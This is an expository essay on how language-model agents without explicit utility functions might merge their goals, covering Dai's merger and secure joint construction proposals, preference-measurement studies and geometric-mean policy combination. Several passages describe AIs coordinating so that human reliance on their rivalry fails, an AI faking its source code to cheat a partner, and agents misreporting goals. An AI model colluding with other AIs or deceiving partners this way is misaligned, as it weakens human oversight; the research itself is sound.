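# How language-model agents without explicit utility functions could combine their goals

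## What it means to combine two agents' goals, and what trained agents lack

In the theory of artificial agents, a merger replaces two agents that have different goals with one agent that pursues an agreed combination of those goals and controls the resources of both. Mergers matter for forecasts about advanced AI because rival systems that could merge easily might come to act as one, and people could then no longer rely on the rivalry to keep the systems in check. Most writing on merger assumes that each agent has a utility function, a rule that assigns every outcome a number, and that the agent chooses by preferring higher numbers. Two such functions are easy to combine by averaging the numbers. The best-known AI systems of 2026 are language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text, and nobody has written a utility function into them.

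### Merger as an alternative to trade

The definition above follows one by the computer engineer Wei Dai. His mailing-list message *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they bear the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts, and missing deals because each side knows things the other does not. Merging removes some of these costs but adds agency costs, which arise because the people who run a firm have interests of their own and the owners must monitor them.

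Dai's suggestion was that two AIs face the same choice with the worst cost of merging taken out. They can build a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their two utility functions (an average in which one function may count for more than the other), and then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. In symbols, if *s* is the share that the parties have agreed for agent A, the new agent maximises

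U(x) = s · U_A(x) + (1 − s) · U_B(x)

over the outcomes *x* that it can bring about. Where the parents also disagree about the facts, Dai would have the new agent average their probabilities in the same way. The new agent has no interests apart from this function, so nobody has to supervise it for ever. Each parent checks once, during construction, that the new agent will in fact pursue the agreed function. Dai thought this check much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running.

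A small example shows what the parties gain. A manufacturer runs two purchasing agents. Agent A keeps costs low and agent B keeps emissions low, and they are to be combined into one agent that gives each goal an equal share. The manufacturer has two orders to place, each with two possible suppliers.

| Order | Supplier | Price | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolts | Cheap | €100 | 10 kg |
| Bolts | Clean | €110 | 9 kg |
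| Steel | Cheap | €100 | 50 kg |
| Steel | Clean | €110 | 10 kg |

Suppose for now that both agents have utility functions, and that A loses one point for every euro and B loses one point for every kilogram. The merged agent then scores the cheap bolts at −55 and the clean ones at −59.5, and the cheap steel at −75 and the clean steel at −60. It buys cheap bolts and clean steel, for a total of €210 and 20 kg of emissions. If the agents instead divide the work, and A happens to get the steel and B the bolts, A buys cheap steel and B buys clean bolts. Together they still spend €210, but they emit 59 kg. They could have reached the better result by swapping orders, but they would have had to notice the swap, agree on it and trust each other to carry it out, and then do the same for the next pair of orders.

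The essayist Scott Alexander made the same point on a larger scale, in a passage in *Values handshakes*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong. One superintelligent AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips, another wants thumbtacks, and both know that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. A war would waste resources, leave the winner vulnerable to third parties, and tempt the loser to use scorched-earth tactics. A treaty could give each side its own part of the universe. Alexander thinks a merger would be better, with both AIs rewriting themselves as one successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. The successor could use each resource for whatever it suits best without any trading, and it would present a united front to outsiders.

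Alexander's mix is not quite the same as Dai's average. Suppose each side's utility rises in proportion to the number of its favourite objects, and any piece of matter can be made into either object equally well. Then an agent that weights paperclips at 0.6 and thumbtacks at 0.4 makes only paperclips. The parties therefore have to agree on how to combine their goals as well as on the shares.

Dai suggested, based on this argument, that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge until only one agent remained. Minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves could get the same benefit by each adopting the common function, provided that someone, perhaps a trusted third party, could verify and enforce the change. He noted that no third party would be available once only two blocs were left.

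In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai added two consequences for people. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed preserving today's laws into the age of AI, hoping that machines that used law to keep the peace among themselves would respect human property under the same law. Dai answered that machines able to merge would not need law among themselves. The second consequence concerns safety. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people shut it down or change it. A corrigible AI apparently could not merge with one that was not corrigible, so corrigibility would make it less competitive.

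### Secure joint construction

All of this depends on the single check at construction. Checking an AI that is already running is hard because, as discussed in the LessWrong question *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, an AI can easily send another a copy of a program, but the copy doesn't show that the sender runs it. One reply treats this as an ordinary question of fact, which an observer might settle by attaching measuring equipment to the other machine's processor. The other machine would have to let the observer in, and the measurements would show only what it is running at the time.

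In an exchange in *Proof of Collusion*, a participant called Nisan describes how an AI could cheat. The AI writes a program that cooperates exactly when its partner cooperates, and shows it to the partner as its own source code. Once the partner cooperates, the AI defects. Every property of the program may be provable, but the proof doesn't show how the AI will behave, because the AI doesn't run on that program. One remedy in the exchange combines tamper-resistant chips, checks on what a machine loads when it starts, and audits of the factories that make the chips.

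Tim Freeman, whom Dai credits with the idea, found a way around the problem, and Dai named it secure joint construction. In its basic form it lets agent A prove to agent B that it runs a program S:

1. A consents to its own replacement by a new machine, A′.
2. A and B set up a manufacturing process that both of them can monitor.
3. Both watch the process and confirm that A′ will run S.
4. A gives all its resources to A′ and shuts down.

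A must shut down and hand everything over so that it has nothing left to cheat with. B then never needs to find out what A was running. If A kept some money or machines, Nisan's trick would work again.

Two agents can merge by building a joint successor, a new AI that takes over the resources of both. They first bargain over a joint decision procedure, exchanging proposals until they agree. They then build the new AI together, each monitoring the construction to make sure that it implements the agreed procedure. Finally, both transfer their resources to it and shut down.

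When another contributor to the debate asked for a version precise enough to program, Dai gave a toy model. It uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Say each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Before the game, each player submits a text to a construction service, which builds one machine for each distinct text, with that text as its program. Each player may then transfer its resources to a machine, which makes the player's moves from then on. Suppose both submit the same program, which cooperates if everybody has transferred and defects otherwise. If both transfer, each gets 3. A player who submits the program but keeps its resources gets at most 1, because the machine defects, so neither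 gains by backing out.

Dai presented this as the equilibrium of the game, but it is not the only one, since two players who ignore the service and defect also have no reason to change. The service makes cooperation safe for players who expect each other to use it.

The model's program is one sentence long, and both players can see what it will do. With a larger program, two agents could confirm that the new machine has loaded the exact file they agreed on and still be unable to tell how it will behave, which is most of the problem when the program is a neural network.

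### What a language-model agent consists of

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next word fragment. To write a reply, a program repeatedly picks a fragment according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The numbers inside the network that determine the probabilities are called its weights, and a large model has many billions of them.

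Pretraining sets the model's weights. The developer feeds the network an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts every weight so that the network predicts the next fragment a little better. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights afterward. The developer may show the model examples of good replies to imitate, or let it write replies and give each one a reward, a score that training tries to increase. In the example, agent A might be a base model fine-tuned with higher rewards for cheaper purchases, and agent B one fine-tuned with higher rewards for lower emissions.

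A developer turns the model into an agent by running it in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as a request for a price list. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's text, and the model uses that result to write its next command. The text the model receives is its prompt, which usually opens with standing instructions from whoever deployed the agent, followed by the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model's policy is the probability it gives to each possible reply or action in each situation. The policy describes what the weights do. It isn't stored as a separate object, and nobody could write it out in full because there are too many possible situations.

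Dai's method requires a utility function that the parties can read and average, and none of these parts is such a function. The weights determine how the agent behaves, but no group of them is labeled "goals", so an engineer who wanted agent A to care a little about emissions would not know which weights to change.

The reward is closer to a utility function, since it is a rule that assigns scores, but it is not part of the network. Training uses it to adjust the weights, and the finished agent runs without it. The agent can also earn full reward without learning the rule behind it. If every price list in training had the cheapest offer at the top, agent A could do this by always choosing the top line. It would behave like an agent whose goal is low costs until a supplier sorted a list by delivery date and a more expensive offer came first.

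The prompt is the only part of an agent that anybody can read and edit, and it can state a goal in plain words. But an instruction such as "keep costs low" affects behavior only through the model's weights, so two models can respond to it quite differently. Habits from fine-tuning also don't disappear just because the prompt specifies something else.

The policy ranks actions in each situation but does not assign values to outcomes. Researchers can look for a utility function that fits an agent's choices, and for some models they may find a good fit. That function would still be an estimate from behaviour, and two agents that wanted to merge would have to decide how far to trust it.

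### The argument over agents without utility functions

Dai saw a version of this weakness in 2008. He wrote that his argument might appear to assume that an intelligence is only an optimisation process, a view he had argued against. He responded by supposing that once an intelligence had satisfied the goals that do not fit this view, its work on the remaining ones could count as optimisation.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in reply to the 2019 post that an advanced AI might well behave as if it maximised a utility function, but that the function could be somewhere in a neural network in a form that is hard to write down. He also doubted that AIs would coordinate more easily than people do. People's bodies make it hard for them to hide from punishment after breaking a promise, whereas a program that can copy itself anywhere may escape. AIs could also differ from one another in goals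 and ways of thinking more than people do, which would make it harder for them to predict each other.

Dai replied that the AIs need only isolate the parts of their networks that encode their utility functions, without writing the functions down, and then optimise for an average of the two parts' outputs. For example, some game-playing programs have one network that scores positions and a search procedure that looks for moves leading to high scores. One could take the scoring networks from two such programs, feed both the same position, average the scores and let a single search procedure use the result, without understanding either network. But Dai added that to decide how much weight to give each side's function, the AIs would probably have to look inside the networks.

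The proposal works only if the scoring part can be separated from the rest of the AI. Dai considered that the two might be too entangled for the AI to separate, but he saw no reason why there should not be nearly equally intelligent AIs whose utility functions do separate cleanly. These would outcompete the others because they could merge and coordinate better. Hanson was sceptical that AIs would be vastly better at coordination, since even agents with perfectly matching values can coordinate badly. Dai replied with a more general argument that designers will be able to search a much larger range of possible minds than evolution did, that they will want minds that coordinate well, and that such minds must exist somewhere in that range.

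This has some force as a claim about the long run, but we can infer little from it about the agents that exist now. Language models get their abilities from a kind of training that has no obvious place for a separable utility function. If building one in made them much less capable, competition would favour agents with entangled goals.

By 2023 the doubt had become common. One LessWrong user wrote that since AIs increasingly seemed unlikely to have explicit utility functions, the claim that they could merge them was not much better than the claim that people could. Dai answered that an AI that improves itself will probably end up with a utility function or some other stable, explicit record of its values, because such a record protects it against manipulation and gradual drift in its values and makes coordination easier. He added that even without utility functions, AIs can negotiate and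 jointly build successors whose values represent a compromise. He expected them to find this far easier than the nearest human equivalent, which may be having and raising children together. Readers had raised that comparison in 2019, along with the marriages that noble families arranged to avoid wars. Dai replied then that people hand their resources to their children as late as they can, which suggests that coordination is not the main reason for having children.

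The joint-successor answer matters more for language-model agents because it does not require each parent to contain something to average. The parties instead need ways to state the compromise, build an agent that follows it, and confirm that they have succeeded.

Ngo returned to the question in 2025, after leaving OpenAI to work independently on a general theory of agency. By then he objected to averaging even in the ideal case. If Alice and Bob each value every extra slice of cake as much as the last, an agent that maximises an average of their utilities will either give all the cake to one of them or not care who gets it, in which case the smallest bribe could sway it. A coin toss would be fair, but the loser would have a strong reason to break the deal. Ngo concluded that the members of a coalition will often want to keep some control each, even if that is less efficient. A critic replied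 that an Alice who really values cake this way should happily accept an agent that gives everything to whichever of them is cheaper to supply, since she gets more on average. Ngo agreed about the ideal case but said the arrangement fails once people can exaggerate or walk away.

In the same discussion, Dai proposed secure joint construction as a way for agents to trust each other. Ngo replied that it helps only if the source code contains an explicit utility function. If the source code is a neural network that nobody can interpret, the parties watch the construction of a machine they don't understand. He also saw a problem in the incentive to misreport goals during bargaining.

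In an exchange about companies, Ngo at first thought that agents with explicit utility functions would not be competitive enough to matter, much as hand-written symbolic AI had lost to deep learning. Then he considered that a company comes fairly close to having an explicit utility function, which is to maximise shareholder value, and that this makes it easier for companies to raise money and buy one another. He argued that royal marriages could join countries, such as those that became Spain, because each country's interests had been simplified to those of its royal family. Similarly, a dictator could join a small ruling council in return for a seat on it, whereas a democracy would be torn over giving its current leader so much power. He concluded that whether agents can merge depends more on whether their goals are legible, meaning that others can read and understand them, than on whether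 the agents maximise expected utility. For example, a neural network could be a perfect maximiser internally and still have goals that nobody can read.

As an example of the opposite case, an agent with legible goals that doesn't maximise utility, Ngo mentioned somebody who wants money but dislikes risk. A commenter pointed out that this example fails, since a gambler who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth dislikes risk and is a textbook utility maximiser. A better example is a purchasing agent that will pay any extra amount for the smallest cut in expected emissions and considers price only to break ties. Its goals fit in one sentence, but no ordinary utility function reproduces all its choices among risky options, because no saving is large enough to justify any increase in expected emissions.

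Legibility seems the more useful idea for agents that consist of weights and a prompt. It replaces an all-or-nothing question about the inside of the network with the question of how accurately the parties can describe each agent's goals, which is a matter of degree. One drawback, which Dai raised, is that if only agents with simple, readable goals can merge, the others come under pressure to simplify their goals before they understand them. Ngo was more hopeful because few existing agents would want this to happen to them, so they have a reason to cooperate in preventing it. Neither offered evidence from actual systems.

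### Four tests for a merged agent

Suppose agents A and B from the purchasing example are language-model agents. Each has a record of purchases, a set of weights and a prompt, but neither network contains an entry such as "minus one point per euro". If someone claims to have combined the two agents at equal shares, by whatever method, we can judge the claim with four tests.

- **The combined agent trades off the two goals in the agreed shares.** On the earlier figures it pays €10 more for steel, which saves 40 kg, and refuses to pay €10 more for bolts, which would save 1 kg. An agent that mentions emissions in every report and always buys the cheaper item fails.
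- **It does so in situations that nobody foresaw.** A supplier may offer a discount for a ten-year contract, or a certificate of doubtful value that promises to offset the emissions. The parties cannot list all such cases while they bargain, and an agent that has only memorised the right answers for bolts and steel has not taken on the goals.
- **It keeps doing so after more training.** The manufacturer will want to update the agent for new software or new tax rules. A utility function in a file of its own would survive the update untouched. In a language model, the update changes weights that may also carry the compromise.
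- **Both sides can check it.** Whoever speaks for low emissions has to be able to confirm that the agent treats them as agreed, without relying on the word of whoever speaks for low costs.

The last two tests are related, and both bear on Dai's reason for preferring merger to trade, which was that the parties would only have to check once. A check at construction covers the agent only as it was built. If later training can shift its goals, the parties have to check again after every update, which is the supervision the merger was supposed to spare them.

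## Finding out what each agent wants

Two agents can't settle on a compromise until each knows what the other is pursuing. Agents A and B from the purchasing example could each write a paragraph about their goals, but a reader can't tell from a mention of low emissions how many euros a saved kilogram is worth to the agent. Economists estimate such figures for people by offering them choices and inferring the values from what they pick, and researchers have begun to do the same with language models.

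### Fitting a scale to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, a 2025 conference paper, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, ranging from the gift of a kayak to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They showed a model two descriptions, labelled A and B, and asked it to answer with the letter of the one it would prefer. They repeated each comparison twenty times, ten in each order, because order affects the answers. When OpenAI's GPT-4o had no firm preference, it often answered "A" whichever outcome was listed there, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards "B". If a model picks by letter in this way, averaging over the two orders shows it choosing each outcome about 50 per cent of the time, which the researchers interpret as indifference.

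Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs. The researchers asked about 8,965 of them, favouring pairs that the estimates so far had placed close together, and fitted a random-utility model to the answers. A model of this kind treats each choice as if the chooser drew a value for each option from a bell curve and took the option with the higher draw. Outcome *x* has a curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

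P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below *t*. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted rates match the observed ones as closely as possible. The means then serve as the model's utilities.

Suppose that every variance is 1, and let *x*, *y* and *z* be three offers of steel. If the agent picks *x* over *y* 76 per cent of the time, the two offers lie 1 apart on the scale, since Φ(1/√2) is 0.76. If it also picks *y* over *z* 76 per cent of the time, *x* lies 2 above *z*, and the agent should pick *x* over *z* about 92 per cent of the time, since Φ(2/√2) is about 0.92. If it instead picks *x* over *z* only 60 per cent of the time, the gap between them should be about 0.36, but no three points on a line have gaps of 1, 1 and 0.36.

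Unequal variances change the predicted rate for *x* over *z*, but never to less than 76 per cent, because √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) + √(σ²(y) + σ²(z)) is always at least as large as √(σ²(x) + σ²(z)). A rate of 60 per cent would therefore mean that no single scale describes the agent. With only twenty answers per pair, chance will produce some triples like this, so researchers test many triples.

### How coherent the choices are

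Mazeika and colleagues ran the procedure on 23 models of widely varying size and checked in several ways whether the answers were consistent. They used the fitted scale to predict answers to pairs they had held back. These predictions were right 92.0 per cent of the time for GPT-4o, against 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. They also report that cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, made up less than 1 per cent of the triples they sampled from the largest models.

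More capable models were more coherent. Across the models, the accuracy of the fitted scale had a correlation of 0.76 with the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. More capable models also came closer to valuing gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, as a utility maximiser would, at the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by probability. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is far above chance if there are many paintings to name, but it leaves many answers unexplained by the scale.

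For a merger, the most useful thing to measure is the rate at which a model trades one thing for another. Mazeika and colleagues estimated these rates by fitting a curve for each good, with utility rising in proportion to the logarithm of the quantity. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but a model may deny any such ranking when asked directly. Agents A and B need to know each other's exchange rate between euros and kilograms, and this example suggests that they shouldn't expect to learn it by asking each other.

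The utilities of the more capable models also resembled one another, which Mazeika and colleagues think comes from overlapping training text. If that holds generally, agents from rival developers may have less to bargain over than one would guess, at least until fine-tuning pulls them apart. (They also used fine-tuning to move a model's preferences towards a chosen target, which bears on how a merger could be carried out.)

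### Whether one scale is enough

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a single ranking can fit an agent's choices well even when the agent has several rankings. They tested seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on four sets of fifty items. The models chose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities had more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, with random labels.

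Their test checks a rule that must hold if one ranking produced all the choices, with the same amount of noise on every item. If *x* usually beats *y* and *y* usually beats *z*, the rate at which *x* beats *z* must be at least the larger of the other two rates. Nearly every combination of model and task broke this rule by more than sampling error would explain. The violations remained when they analyzed each wording and order separately. In one case GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

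Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking could explain the data, however noisy. This goes a little too far, since the rule assumes equal noise and Mazeika and colleagues fit a separate variance for each outcome. Suppose *x* and *y* have very little noise and *x* beats *y* 90 per cent of the time, while *z* is extremely noisy and lies just below them on average. Then *x* beats *z* barely more than half the time, which breaks the rule even though a single scale produced every choice. The athlete's case is harder to explain this way, because under Mazeika and colleagues' model an option wins more than half the time only if it has the higher mean, so three options can't each beat the next more than half the time in a circle.

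Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with several rankings, which assumes that each answer follows one ranking drawn at random with fixed probabilities. This often predicted choices left out of the fitting better than a single ranking did. For the runaway car, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for human participants. They suggest that training on text by millions of people with incompatible values leaves a language model with several sets of values, something like a parliament. But OLMo 3 7B also needed about 4.9 rankings for the populations of cities, which don't depend on values, so at least some of the extra rankings are probably competing guesses or shortcuts.

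The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues tested their fit on random pairs from a list that includes both an asteroid impact and a coffee mug. Many of those pairs must have been easy, and a scale can get 92 per cent of them right and still fail on close calls. Chawla's items are much more alike, and the models are fairly small, while coherence seems to grow with size. But a purchasing agent mostly has to choose between similar offers, so agent A's side would learn little about how agent B will buy steel from a good score on such a varied list.

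Models show a related weakness when they answer with amounts instead of choices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. Someone who would pay €30 for one item and €20 for another should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus €10. The models' judgments departed so far from this kind of arithmetic that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. The models were estimating somebody else's preferences, so the result doesn't show that their own are inconsistent. But agent B would face the same task if it had to represent an environmental department's wishes.

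Some of the inconsistency may be error, which one can try to model separately. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that a model answers some fraction of questions at random and otherwise tends to choose the option with the higher utility. It combines ten established choice tests from economics, including tests of how a model treats other people and the environment, because no single test can pin down every part of the utility function. It then compares this function with the preferences implied by how the models play strategic games. This comes much closer to what A and B need, because it puts money and the environment into one function and checks that function against a different kind of behaviour.

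### Rewording, personas and long contexts

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their results depended on how they asked the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, replaced the labels A and B, and placed the questions after long software-engineering logs. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. In the longest test, the utilities of seven outcomes barely changed as the log grew in ten steps. They ran these checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

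Survey questions give much less stable results. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked several models about cultural values and changed only the presentation, such as whether the answer scale ran upwards or downwards. Every model's answers shifted significantly. Part of the difference probably comes from the format, since asking forced choices in both orders cancels one large source of bias. Part of it may come from how stability is measured. A correlation over 500 very different outcomes stays high as long as the asteroid remains near the bottom and the fall in poverty near the top, even if agent B would no longer pay €10 to save 40 kg when the question is worded differently.

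Instructions change a model's preferences much more than wording does, as expected, since a model can play many personas and the prompt selects among them. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) measured which tasks Gemma-3-27B preferred as an ordinary assistant and under an "evil" persona. The two sets of utilities had a correlation of −0.15. A prompt as short as "you adore cheese" raised the model's preference for tasks about cheese.

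Preferences therefore belong to a model together with its prompt. If the manufacturer's two agents run under standing instructions, testing the models without those instructions would measure the wrong thing. So would testing them with the instructions but without the long record of purchases they normally have in context. The software logs in *Utility Engineering* are only partly reassuring about leaving out that record, because they were unrelated to the choices. A month of supplier emails about prices and carbon might have more effect.

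### Choices and conduct

An agent's answer to a hypothetical question may not predict what it does when it acts. To reduce this problem, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out. The models showed stable preferences, for example preferring technical work to real-estate work and explaining concepts to giving relationship advice. These preferences were stronger and more coherent in more capable models, in agreement with Mazeika. However, the only consequence of a choice was more text to write.

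Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers. They first used Mazeika's method to fit utilities for seven models over religions, animal species, countries and policies. These utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4 per cent. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays, grant abstracts and translations, as part of a fictional competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Other language models, which couldn't see the prize, judged which piece was better.

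The judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), so the prize made no detectable difference. The models could do better, since the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time when the prompt simply urged them to do their best. But the models did not ignore the prize altogether. When it was a harmful cause, the judges preferred their work only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no named cause.

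Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in a choice test are no evidence that the preferences affect behaviour in other settings. I would put the limit on their result a little differently from how a reader worried about mergers might take it. -

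## What the combined behaviour should look like

Answers to a preference test predict an agent's behaviour poorly, so the parties to a merger need a target for the behaviour itself, namely the probability that the merged agent should give to each possible reply in each situation. For agents tuned with rewards, such a target can be calculated from the two tuned agents' probabilities alone, so nobody has to write down what either agent wants.

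### The best policy for one reward

Developers rarely train a model on reward alone, because a model that moves too far from its starting point tends to find strange replies that score well and read badly. They subtract a penalty for leaving the reference policy, which is the model's policy before reward training. For a fixed prompt, let π(y) be the probability that a policy gives to reply *y*, let π_ref be the reference policy, and let R(y) be the reward. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

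J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where both sums run over all replies. The first sum is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the policy has not moved and grows as it moves away. The number β sets the price of moving. The best policy is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( R(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the equation for the reward, which gives R(y) = β log( π\*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β log Z. Putting that into J cancels the reference policy and leaves

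J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π\*(y) )

Only the last sum depends on π, and it is a divergence from π\*. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so no policy does better than π\*.

### The best policy for two rewards

Suppose training has brought agent A to the best policy for its reward R_A and agent B to the best policy for R_B, from the same reference policy and with the same β. The parties have agreed on a share *s* for A, so the merged agent should be the best policy for s·R_A + (1 − s)·R_B. Putting this sum into the formula gives an expression that splits into two factors:

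π_ref · exp( (s·R_A + (1 − s)·R_B)/β ) = [π_ref · exp(R_A/β)]^s · [π_ref · exp(R_B/β)]^(1−s)

The two powers of π_ref on the right multiply back to π_ref. Apart from constants, the brackets are the tuned policies π_A and π_B. The target is therefore

π_AB(y) = π_A(y)^s · π_B(y)^(1−s) / Z′

with Z′ again making the probabilities add up to 1. This is a geometric mean of the two policies with the shares as exponents. Taking logarithms turns it into an ordinary average: apart from a constant, log π_AB is *s* times log π_A plus (1 − s) times log π_B.

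In the next example, the purchasing agents choose among three bids for one order, and the reference policy picks each bid equally often. The figures below are for β = 1 and equal shares.

| Bid | Reward for A | Reward for B | Agent A | Agent B | Target | Average of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 2 | 0 | 57% | 8% | 27% | 33% |
| Greenest | 0 | 2 | 8% | 57% | 27% | 33% |
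| Middle | 1.5 | 1.5 | 35% | 35% | 45% | 35% |

The middle bid is neither agent's favourite, but it is the best for the merged agent because its combined reward is 1.5 and the other two bids get 1 each. Taking the geometric mean makes the middle bid the most likely because it multiplies the two agents' probabilities. The cheapest bid gets the square root of 0.57 × 0.08, about 0.21, while the middle bid keeps its 0.35, and rescaling gives the percentages in the table. Averaging the probabilities is equivalent to tossing a coin and letting the winner choose, which can't make the middle bid more likely than it was under either agent. Each agent's average reward is also lower under the coin toss, at 1.17 instead of 1.23.

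The gap between the averaged probabilities and the target widens when training optimises more strongly. With β = 0.25, agent A picks the cheapest bid 88 per cent of the time and the middle one 12 per cent. Averaging the probabilities leaves the middle bid at 12 per cent, while the target gives it 79 per cent.

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the two ways of averaging into one mathematical family and calls the geometric mean "consensus-seeking". The geometric mean is the policy with the smallest share-weighted total divergence from its parents, which gives the parties a reason to accept it even if they doubt that any reward lies behind an agent's behaviour. A drawback in bargaining is that a parent with any share, however small, can rule out a reply by giving it a probability of exactly zero. Networks seldom give exact zeros, though,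 and a tiny probability counts in proportion to the parent's share.

### The reward implied by a tuned agent

Solving the formula for the reward, as in the proof above, also gives a way to read a reward off an agent. Anyone who can run both agent A and its reference policy can compute

R_A(y) = β log( π_A(y) / π_ref(y) ) + a constant

The logarithms for the three bids are 0.54, −1.46 and 0.04. Adding 1.46 to each gives the original rewards of 2, 0 and 1.5. A party could use this method if the developer had lost the original scoring rule or kept it secret.

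The implied reward falls well short of the utility function that Dai's merger needs. Its constant changes from prompt to prompt, so it can compare replies to the same prompt but can't rank one situation above another. It also scores replies rather than outcomes in the world. If agent A has learned to take the top line of every price list, its implied reward is high for the top line, and we can't tell from the reward values whether its goal is low cost.

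The calculation also cannot detect that training stopped too soon, since every policy is exactly optimal for its own implied reward. Suppose agent A's training ended early, when it chose the cheapest, greenest and middle bids 45, 20 and 35 per cent of the time. The implied rewards are then about 0.8, 0 and 0.6. Combining A at equal shares with a fully trained agent B gives 21, 39 and 40 per cent, so B's favourite comes up nearly twice as often as A's, as if A had been given a smaller share.

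*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound on the loss from imperfectly trained parents. If every log-probability in each parent lies within L of its optimum, and neither the parents nor the optimal policies diverge from the reference by more than C, the combination falls short of the best J by at most 2·exp(C)·L. In the example, this bound is about 2.5, more than the whole range of the rewards, while the actual shortfall is about 0.03. The bound is too loose to be very informative, so experiments are needed to find out whether real training comes close enough to the optimum.

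Experiments so far, on small models, are fairly encouraging. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, split a collection of preference data, which pairs higher-scoring replies with lower-scoring ones, into nine sources and tuned models from four families on each source separately. They added up the resulting changes in log-probability and compared the sum with the change in a model tuned on several sources in turn. The two never differed by more than twice the difference between repeated runs of the same training. They compared only the scores of finished replies and did not generate text from the combination.

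Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) did generate text in *PoEM*. They tuned copies of a 0.6-billion-weight model on separate rewards and combined them by the formula. For comparison, they trained another copy directly on the combined reward. The combination recovered most of the gain from direct training, often with an error no larger than the difference between two training runs. On mathematics problems, they combined a model tuned for correct answers with one tuned for length. The combination came close to the directly trained model on both measures, and neither of the combined models alone matched it on both.

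Hamidieh and colleagues also found that the changes in twenty models' behaviour varied along only about half as many independent directions as the rewards that produced them. This may be because training on quite different rewards has common side effects. If so, an implied reward contains these side effects as well as the intended goal, and a merged agent inherits them.

### Multi-objective decoding

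Shi and colleagues turned the formula into a method for generating replies, called multi-objective decoding, that requires no further training. Given the prompt and the reply so far, both tuned models assign a probability to every possible next fragment. For each fragment, a program takes the geometric mean of the two probabilities, weighted by the agreed shares. It adds the fragment with the highest mean to the reply and repeats the process.

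For their main test they fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-weight model released by Meta, on conversations with an assistant. From this reference model they trained three versions with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They compared their method with weight averaging and with training a fresh model on the summed reward. Their method clearly beat weight averaging for each pair of goals, and they proved that weight averaging can miss the target altogether. Retraining did better on harmlessness and humour together, but it needs a new training run whenever the goals' shares change.

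With all three goals weighted equally, multi-objective decoding scored 12.8 per cent higher than weight averaging. The underlying scores are less impressive when compared with the averages for the single-goal models.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for helpfulness only | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Tuned for harmlessness only | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
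| Tuned for humour only | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Weight averaging | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

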